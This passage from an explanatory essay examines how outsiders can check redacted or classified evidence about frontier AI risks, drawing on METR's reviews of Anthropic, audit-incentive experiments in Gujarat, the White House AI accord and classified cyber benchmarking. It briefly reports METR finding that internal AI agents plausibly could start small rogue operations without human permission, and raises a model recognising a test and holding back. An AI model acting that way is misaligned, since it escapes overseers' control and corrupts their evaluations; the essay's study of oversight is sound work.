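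| METR's November 2026 assessment | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Could accelerate other AI developers | High |

The investigation also showed how much a public report's wording can differ from the private version's. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

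The public wording was true, but readers told only that the number was below two might imagine a reassuring 1.3 or 1.5, which the private version would have ruled out.

The difference matters for the policy because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is part of the threshold that can make outside review compulsory. Doubling the speed of research is not necessarily enough to cross it. In July, Anthropic had clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating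 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company appeared to have crossed it.

Anthropic disagreed when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 that month, a decision Mowshowitz criticised in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. On November 19, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. Anthropic may have changed its mind about the threshold since the release, or the report may refer to something else.

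The rule on compulsory review therefore has a weakness. Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed the threshold, and much of the evidence outsiders would need to challenge that decision is sealed. In this case the company had invited METR in anyway, and METR could publish its disagreement. Readers then knew that the question was open, but they didn't have enough evidence to settle it.

### How redactions affect readers

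Specialists may value a marked redaction for what it reveals, but other readers may take it as a sign of a cover-up. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Classified or Coverup?*, using the theory that a missile brought down TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded off New York in 1996. In two preregistered experiments, they showed one group official-looking documents that countered the theory, a second group the same documents with apparent redactions, and a control group neither version.

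The clean documents consistently reduced belief in the conspiracy theory compared with the control group, while the seemingly redacted ones reduced it less or not at all. The documents were otherwise identical, so the redaction marks must have weakened the correction.

This seems to conflict with the disclosure game of Jin and colleagues, in which many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld information. The two experiments differ in many ways, and one concerned a conspiracy theory about a plane crash, not a risk report. But together they suggest that people may overlook a fact that a company never mentions and become suspicious when it admits to removing one.

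If so, the public may trust a company less if it marks its redactions than if it leaves the same material out of its draft. The marked version is still better for anyone who wants to judge the evidence, because it gives employees, reviewers and journalists a specific passage to ask about, as Claude's objection to the missing incident did.

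## Can an outside reviewer vouch for evidence the public cannot see?

When METR told readers that Anthropic's redactions had little influence on its conclusions, readers had to take METR's word for it. With an outside reviewer, readers still have to trust someone, but the reviewer has less reason to mislead them than a company selling a product. This helps only if the reviewer saw enough of the evidence, knew enough to understand it, had nothing to gain from a favorable verdict, and was free to publish criticism.

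### How a review can fail

Suppose the company with the cyber test asks a reviewer to confirm that its model solved six of 50 tasks. If she sees only the score sheet, she can confirm only that the ticks add up to six. If she also has the transcripts, she can check whether each task was marked correctly. To find out whether the model would have done better with other tools, she needs access to the model and time to work with it.

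Reviewers often get little time or access. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the evaluation group Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside evaluators can often only query a model and read its answers, without examining its internal workings. The paper proposes three levels of access, with the lowest for minor updates and the highest for cases such as a release that depends on the reviewer's result. Even an honest reviewer with poor access will pass dangerous models because, like a weak test, the reviewer will fail to detect the danger.

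A reviewer can also misread the transcripts, even if she has all 50. She may not notice that 15 of the 44 failures happened because the simulated network crashed, or that the model recognised the test and held back. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators understand how models behave and professional auditors understand governance and controls, but neither skill qualifies someone to assess everything. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she benefits if companies think they need both kinds of expertise.

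Some tests are too demanding for almost any outsider to repeat. To estimate what a malicious user could do with its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the company's methods and results instead of redoing the work. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers could see where the reviewers and the company disagreed.

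A reviewer's freedom to publish matters because a company that can block bad reviews can keep looking for a good one. The strict reviewer in the earlier calculation would pass only 10% of dangerous models, and that reviewer's approval cuts a 10% risk to 1.2%. If a company hired ten such reviewers and published only the most favorable verdict, at least one would pass a dangerous model about 65% of the time, assuming they make mistakes independently. The published approval would then cut the risk only to about 6.7%, although readers would see what looks like a single strict review. A veto also helps a company that hires just one reviewer, because it can keep a bad review secret.

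METR's favourable verdicts are more believable because it has also published unfavourable ones. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR had seen non-public material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) released the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

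### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects reviewers comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator.

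The plants chose and paid their own auditors, although the rules otherwise looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

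The researchers changed the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. These colleges never audited the plants in the study themselves.
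4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept the usual system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings in both groups.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
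|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between the two | 29 points | 5 points |
| Share of the auditors' "within the limit" readings that were wrong | At least 34% | At least 8% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The last row, calculated from the others, shows the chance that a reading was over the limit when the auditor reported it as compliant. That chance was about 34% under the usual system, where 44% of all readings were over the limit, and about 8% under the reformed system, where 38% were.

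The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For one pollutant, soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors under the usual system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors apparently chose numbers low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed group, so better auditors cannot explain the result. Auditors' honesty may still matter, but choosing auditors for good character would have left most of the problem in Gujarat unsolved.

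About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. The dirtiest plants accounted for the improvement, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mostly for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The difference also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine.

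The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this change had its own effect. The researchers warned that the benefits could fade over time, for instance if the colleges started colluding with the auditors.

### Few auditors and few clients

Pooled funding is probably the easiest part of the reform to copy in AI. Companies could pay into a fund that hires reviewers, so no reviewer would depend on one company's fee. But AI reviewers also need access to models. A plant in Gujarat that refused an audit risked closure, whereas AI companies can mostly choose whether to invite reviewers. A reviewer with secure funding might therefore still go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

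Random assignment would work less well for frontier AI. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms served several hundred plants, so a randomly assigned auditor gained little by pleasing any one plant. If three capable reviewers served six frontier AI companies, each reviewer would soon be assigned to every company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's business. Reviewers of frontier AI probably do, but longer assignments also give the two sides more time to become friendly.

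When there are few reviewers, each one's reputation matters more. Duflo and colleagues think a market with few auditors can encourage accurate reports even when clients choose and pay the auditor. They add that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without a regulator.

Re-checks would work for facts that someone can measure twice. A second team could rerun ten of the 50 cyber tasks and compare its results with the first team's, as long as the company kept the same version of the model available. It could not re-check a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is "very low", because nobody can measure that risk. For the same reason, paying reviewers for accuracy would reward careful measurement but not good judgement about rare disasters.

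The drop in factory pollution is the result least likely to be repeated with frontier models. Once the reports became accurate, plants in Gujarat had reason to fear the regulator. The White House's order on testing frontier models gives officials no power to block a release, so an accurate bad report could influence a developer only through customers, investors, courts or embarrassment.

### Re-running confidential health data

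A study of air pollution in six American cities shows that outsiders can check sealed evidence thoroughly. Harvard researchers followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years and reported in 1993 that the death rate, adjusted for smoking and other differences, was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on this Six Cities study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997.

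Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality and would not publish their records, but it agreed to let a team chosen by the Health Effects Institute examine them. The EPA and the motor industry jointly fund the institute. Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa led the team, and a separate panel reviewed its work.

The team published its reanalysis in 2000. It compared samples of the computer records with the original questionnaires and death certificates and found few errors, though a programming fault had cut short the follow-up of some participants. When the team repeated Harvard's main calculation, it got an increase of 28% instead of 26%. It then tried other statistical methods and tested other possible explanations for the deaths, and still found a link with pollution.

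The team also found that the link was stronger among people with less education. In a larger American Cancer Society study, which the team reanalysed at the same time, the link with fine particles weakened after they allowed for sulphur dioxide. Reviewers asked only to approve the original result would have had little reason to look for either finding.

This review met all four conditions reasonably well. The team saw the individual records, had the statistical skill to use them, was funded by both sides and published what it found. But it used Harvard's data, so it could not tell whether the six cities were typical or correct flaws in how Harvard had chosen participants. A reviewer who reruns the same 50 tasks from the cyber test has the same problem.

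The reanalysis did not end the political dispute. In 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data. The committee's Republican leaders then promoted bills to stop the agency from relying on "secret science", their term for studies whose data were not public. The House passed several versions, but the Senate passed none. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a milder rule that gave less weight to important studies if outsiders could not get the data needed to validate them. A federal court threw it out within weeks.

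Supporters argued that people who have to pay for a regulation should be able to check the science behind it. Opponents replied that researchers cannot publish medical records, so the rule would set aside some of the best evidence on health. The opponents had the stronger argument, at least for the Six Cities study, because a capable team had already reanalyzed its data without publishing them. But the critics wanted to check the data themselves, and an outside review cannot satisfy people who insist on that.

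A rule against sealed evidence would have helped polluters, because the Harvard data supported tighter limits on pollution. In AI, sealed evidence usually supports a company's claim that its product is safe, so the same rule would make that claim harder to defend. It is therefore consistent to think that the EPA should use confidential health studies and that AI companies should get little credit for confidential tests that nobody else has examined.

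### Who controls the reviewer's report?

METR had unusual freedom as a reviewer when it prepared its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Between mid-February and mid-March, it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI.

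METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report or its conclusions. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue operations, but lacked the means to make them very hard to stop. A company with full control over the text might well have softened that conclusion.

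METR stated at the top of the report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. This is more useful than a general promise of openness, because readers learn from it that the unflagged redactions would not have changed METR's mind. The statement is still METR's own judgement, which it called subjective. The companies removed some interesting supporting details that METR did not consider important enough to flag. Unlike METR's four criteria for Anthropic's redactions, the statement does not cover whether the companies' reasons for redacting were right.

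METR disclosed several other weaknesses. One was that, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project without METR telling the public. A company could therefore have read a damning private report and withdrawn, and readers of a published list of four participants could not tell whether a fifth had joined and left.

METR also said it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and this affected its decisions. It challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason to. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader who commented on METR's post thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. That fits the Gujarat evidence, although Gujarat's auditors, unlike METR,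 were never open about the problem.

OpenAI's usual terms for outside testers give the company more control. In November 2025 it published excerpts from its contracts for pre-release testing. Testers may use their work in non-commercial research and publications, but OpenAI must first approve in writing anything they want to publish. OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It pays testers who accept payment, and the payment never depends on the results.

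Under the contracts, confidential information includes the testers' own work for OpenAI, the output of any unreleased model version, and the terms of the contract itself. A tester who found a serious problem in an early version might therefore be unable to describe it after the company had released a different one. She might also be unable to explain why, so it is valuable that OpenAI published the excerpts. In one of them, most information stops being confidential after two years, but trade secrets do not.

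Outsiders have published despite these terms. METR and the security firm Irregular both released reports on GPT-5 after OpenAI reviewed them, and Apollo Research released one on o1. But readers cannot tell whether OpenAI refused permission for other reports.

A survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, shows how much companies' arrangements for outside testing differ. OpenAI said outsiders can publish freely about tests they run on a released model but need approval to publish results from pre-release tests. OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards include from outside reports. Elon Musk's xAI said it had not commissioned any outside testing of dangerous capabilities before release.

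The Chinese company Zhipu AI appears to have given the most generous answer. It selected four publication arrangements, including one in which the company promises in advance to reproduce an outsider's report without redactions. But it would not name its testers, and wrote that it intended to share the model with them. The answer is nearly useless as evidence because nobody can ask unnamed testers what they were allowed to publish, or whether they had tested anything yet.

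### Grading the audit

"Independently reviewed" could mean anything from spending a week asking a model questions to inspecting a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can offer | Is it possible yet? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly findings about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes; it matches the best current practice, and would be the baseline for all frontier AI |
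| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | No |
| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything that matters | No |

Even the best audits that companies now allow would therefore leave room for deception. This matters when a company keeps its evidence sealed, because readers cannot use the published record to catch what the auditor missed.

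Under the proposal, auditors would also disclose their financial ties to the companies, wait before moving between audit work and industry, and use standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They would choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. They would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer applied, because a software update can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

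Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw auditors' accreditation. They model it on the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies. Such a body could do what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat if it re-examined a sample of audits instead of only checking paperwork. But the American accounting reforms left companies paying their own auditors, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where a reform had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

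Under the proposal, boards and executives would receive the full audit report, as would regulators in some cases, but the public might get only a summary or a redacted version. These would have the familiar problems of summaries and redactions, although the audit itself would at least come from outside the company. It would help if the auditor, not the company, wrote the summary.

Several people who worked on the proposal belong to organisations that already evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations could gain work from the proposal, but their staff also know better than most how little access auditors get. According to the paper, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim.

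### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor that also checks them, and an independent board committee that oversees everything.

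The accord is voluntary. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The writer, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government, would have struck out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way.

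After a meeting with officials on December 3, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 (CNA, 2026). They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. The first deadline left them only four weeks to find an auditor, agree on access and rule out conflicts of interest.

Companies are largely free to choose these auditors. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Desai complains that it also doesn't define independence, so a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls. Her business would benefit from stricter standards, but the Gujarat experiment supports her concern. Each AI company will pick its own auditor and presumably pay it, and nobody has announced any re-checks.

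The auditor's task is also narrow. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes wording that calls for assessments of whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but controls can operate as intended and still be weak. In the cyber example, the auditor could confirm that the company ran its 50 tasks and compared the score with its danger line, without asking whether the tasks were too easy or the line too high.

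The auditors do not have to publish anything, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results either. The auditors report to the board committee, which can keep the findings private. A company can therefore keep its promise and announce that it has an independent auditor without telling the public what the auditor concluded.

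State law may fill some of the gap. Under SB 53, a large developer could be fined for misrepresenting an auditor's findings about catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring adds that Illinois requires safety audits, and that in October California created a process for validating AI auditors. Validation could help ensure that auditors are competent, but a competent auditor can still be forbidden to publish.

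An auditor could tell the public a good deal without revealing any sealed evidence. For the cyber test, it might write:

> We read all 50 transcripts and reran ten randomly chosen tasks on the version the company released. We agree that the model solved six. We did not have time to test it with specialist tools. The company paid us a fixed fee. It could remove attack techniques from this statement but could not change our conclusions, and it removed nothing.

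A reader could then accept the score and ask what the model might do with better tools.

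## What can be said about classified tests?

An auditor can publish a statement about sealed evidence only if none of the facts in it are classified. Since June 2026 the United States has had a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computers, so government officials now decide whether the public learns some of the most important results. They have also kept the review's rules secret, although many of their critics accept that the tests themselves should stay classified.

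### The June 2026 order

The White House's June 2 order calls for a "classified benchmarking process", a set of standard tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The order also calls for a voluntary framework for developers, but does not describe this framework as classified. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered and give officials access to it for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

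The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Officials went over it with invited companies on August 4, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. An unnamed official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it.

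The secrecy matters more than the word "voluntary" suggests. The June order gives officials no power to block a release, but according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within 90 minutes. The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for trusted partners only, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30. It has not published the partners' names or how it chose them. A company that was not chosen could not tell whether it had failed a security check or lacked the right contacts.

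Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over the limits of executive power, requested the framework and related records on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four federal agencies on September 1, arguing that the records would lose their value within weeks because developers release new models so often. Later that month it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining a related cybersecurity programme, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both the framework and the programme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government refused on October 30 to release any of the records.

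### A list of 30 withheld records

The government did have to list what it was withholding. Such a list is called a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case in which Robert Vaughn, a law professor, sought reports on how federal agencies managed their staff. The D.C. Circuit recognised that requesters cannot argue effectively about documents they have never seen, and that judges cannot easily read everything themselves. An agency therefore has to describe each document or passage it withholds and explain which legal exemption applies and why. It also has to release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

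Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index in this case:

| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, with a discussion of legal authority | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

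Exemption 1 protects classified national security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another law makes secret, in this case a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 is the commercial exemption that kept Boeing's records private, and Exemption 5 covers privileged internal advice.

Readers can learn a little from this list. The framework is only seven pages long, so it probably contains few details of the tests. The first message about trusted partners dates from five weeks before the framework, so officials were deciding who would get early access before they had finished the rules. They sent more than two such messages a week on average, which suggests that early access had become routine.

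The index does not show what the framework requires, which companies take part or which models it covers. It also lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the related programme in which companies and the government coordinate fixes for software flaws. Readers cannot tell whether the government has no written terms or failed to find them.

The national security claim is puzzling because Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, and in August an official described the framework as unclassified. The official may have been imprecise, or somebody may have classified the document later. US rules allow officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official. If the government did this, it should be able to tell the court who classified the document and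 when.

The claim to privileged advice depends partly on whether the framework is finished. This exemption generally protects advice officials receive before a decision, but not a policy they have adopted. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that companies reviewed the "current draft" on August 4, while Axios called the framework completed. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), defenders of the secrecy say the document is still evolving. But a government can revise any policy, and if companies already follow this one, calling it a draft is a weak reason to keep it secret.

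The government also claims presidential communications privilege, which protects confidential advice to the president. Courts treat it as harder to overcome than other privileges, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. The privilege seems to fit the draft order better than it fits a framework that officials have shown to companies.

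Much of the withheld draft order may already be public. Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, and the withheld draft is dated two days later. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, wrote that the final order was nearly identical to the leak. The sensitive part is therefore probably the legal discussion, which is the part Protect Democracy wants.

No court appears to have ruled on these claims by early December 2026. The judge could read all 60 pages in private in an afternoon. Congress explicitly gave judges the power to review withheld records privately in freedom of information cases in 1974, two decades after the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its B-29 accident report even from the trial judge. But judges usually defer to officials who plausibly explain how disclosure would harm national security. Protect Democracy probably has a better chance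 of getting parts of the framework than the names of the partners.

### What the secrecy protects

The argument for secrecy is strongest for the content of the tests, which could help attackers, as in the cyber example. A rival government could also learn from it which attacks the NSA considers important and how capable American models have become.

Published tests also lose their value once models have learned them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the government's AI testing centre, raises this problem in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A developer that knew the exact score at which a model counts as dangerous could also adjust its model to score just below it.

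The reasons for classifying the tests are poor reasons to hide how the review works. Protect Democracy said in its complaint that it was not seeking classified information, including the tests and the thresholds. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right made a similarly limited request in September, asking for the "parameters of the process" (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

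The argument that disclosure would enable gaming is especially weak for the framework, because the government has already shown it to AI developers, who have the strongest incentive to game the review. Withholding it from journalists and academics does not stop a developer from exploiting it, and makes it less likely that outsiders will notice if one does.

Some of what critics want could still help an attacker, so the items need separate treatment:

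| Item | What an adversary could learn | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority for the review | Nothing about any model | Publish |
| Who runs the tests | Which organisations to target, though the order already names several | Publish the organisations, but not individual staff |
| A definition of "covered" in words | Which broad kinds of attack worry officials | Publish |
| The numerical danger line | What score to stay below | Show to a cleared reviewer |
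| Criteria for trusted partners | A little about how to pose as a suitable partner | Publish, except for detailed security checks |
| Names of trusted partners | Who has access to an unreleased model | Withhold until release, then reconsider |
| Whether a model is covered | That it is good at hacking | Publish when the model is released |
| Overall score | Roughly how useful the model is to an attacker | Publish a range or an average |
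| Tasks and transcripts | Working attack techniques | Withhold |

The government has a better case for withholding the partners' names than its critics acknowledge. Someone who wanted to steal or misuse an unreleased model could use the names to look for the partner with the weakest security. The government instead says that the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Either concern could justify removing names from the 28 messages, but not withholding the criteria for choosing partners from the public.

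Facts that are harmless separately can reveal more together. Suppose the danger line in the cyber example were public. If officials then announced that a model was covered, everyone would know that it had solved at least 20 tasks. A foreign government would learn little from this about a model that anyone can use, because it could test the model itself. It would learn more about an unreleased model, or about what a released model could do without its safeguards.

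### Has the government's testing centre stopped publishing?

The US government has published the results of some tests of dangerous AI capabilities. In late 2024, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the Commerce Department and then had a different name, published reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But CAISI has not published most of its work. In May 2026, according to the Miami Herald, it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

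On June 9 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the new order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The Commerce Department had already removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Republican senator Ted Budd then asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), he supported the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

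In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said that the centre, by then renamed CAISI, had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, because on July 17, more than five weeks after the reported instruction, the centre released *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model that anyone can download.

On July 23 the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites a later American assessment of GLM-5.3, a model launched in August. The centre has also kept publishing guidance, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft as recently as November 24. "SI", short for super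 intelligence, is now the administration's official term for AI.

The centre seems to have stopped issuing separate reports on new American models, while it continues to issue assessments of Chinese ones. Readers should treat these reports as a selection, as Milgrom's buyer treats the favourable facts a salesman chooses to share. The reports may be accurate about Chinese models and still omit what Americans most need to know about the models they use.

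The Kimi K3 report nevertheless shows how much officials can disclose. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On average, the best American models used 20 of them to run their own code, the most serious outcome, while Kimi K3 never did.

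The report also states that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards and that the simulated network had no active defenders. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models that people cannot download did so in six and seven. The text does not name the American models and gives most of their results as averages, which partly hides how well each one did.

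So officials were willing to reveal roughly how good American models are at hacking when the comparison showed that a Chinese model was behind. It is hard to see why a similar summary for a new American model would be too dangerous. The averages do give each company some protection, but officials could also average several models' results in a regular public report.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also publishes comparisons with named American models. It found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. It estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the frontier. Those two Claude models were no longer Anthropic's best, so the results revealed little about the newest systems, but they gave defenders some idea of how long they had to prepare.

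Readers also need to know who did the testing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the American centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A centre in this position might find it harder to publish bad news about an American company, though none of this shows that its results are wrong.

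### Security grades at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes the results of its security inspections without the details. It grades problems at power plants by colour, from green for very low significance through white and yellow to red. It publishes its findings on ordinary safety in full, but in 2004 it stopped publishing findings on security because they might help terrorists. In 2006 it began releasing the cover letters of security inspection reports. The letters show whether inspectors found a problem and whether it was green or "greater than green", but not what it was.

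A bad grade could point attackers to a weak plant, so the operator has to fix a serious gap, or take temporary measures such as posting extra guards, without waiting for publication. Attackers should no longer be able to exploit the weakness by the time the grade is public.

Similarly, the NRC's public security rules describe the kinds of attack that plants must be able to defeat, including trained groups with automatic weapons, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and other specifics secret. A mock attack force tests each plant's defences at least every three years. The NRC reports to Congress every year, and the public version of the report gives totals for the industry. An AI agency could likewise publish the kinds of cyberattack it tests for and keep the tasks secret.

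The grade "greater than green" covers everything from a white finding to a red one, so residents near a plant cannot tell a moderate problem from a very serious one. It also doesn't show whether the secret standard is strict enough, or how it was set. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft revision of the standard after the industry objected. This created the appearance that the NRC was considering what plants could afford to defend against, not just what terrorists might do.

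Knowing who ran the tests was useful too. In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association hired Wackenhut, which guarded about half the plants, to supply the mock attackers. Critics could object to this conflict of interest without knowing the attack plans.

Grades also depend on what inspectors notice. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty. The NRC had already received a written warning about sleeping guards and passed it to the plant's owner, which said it could not substantiate the claim. The NRC acted after a television station obtained the video.

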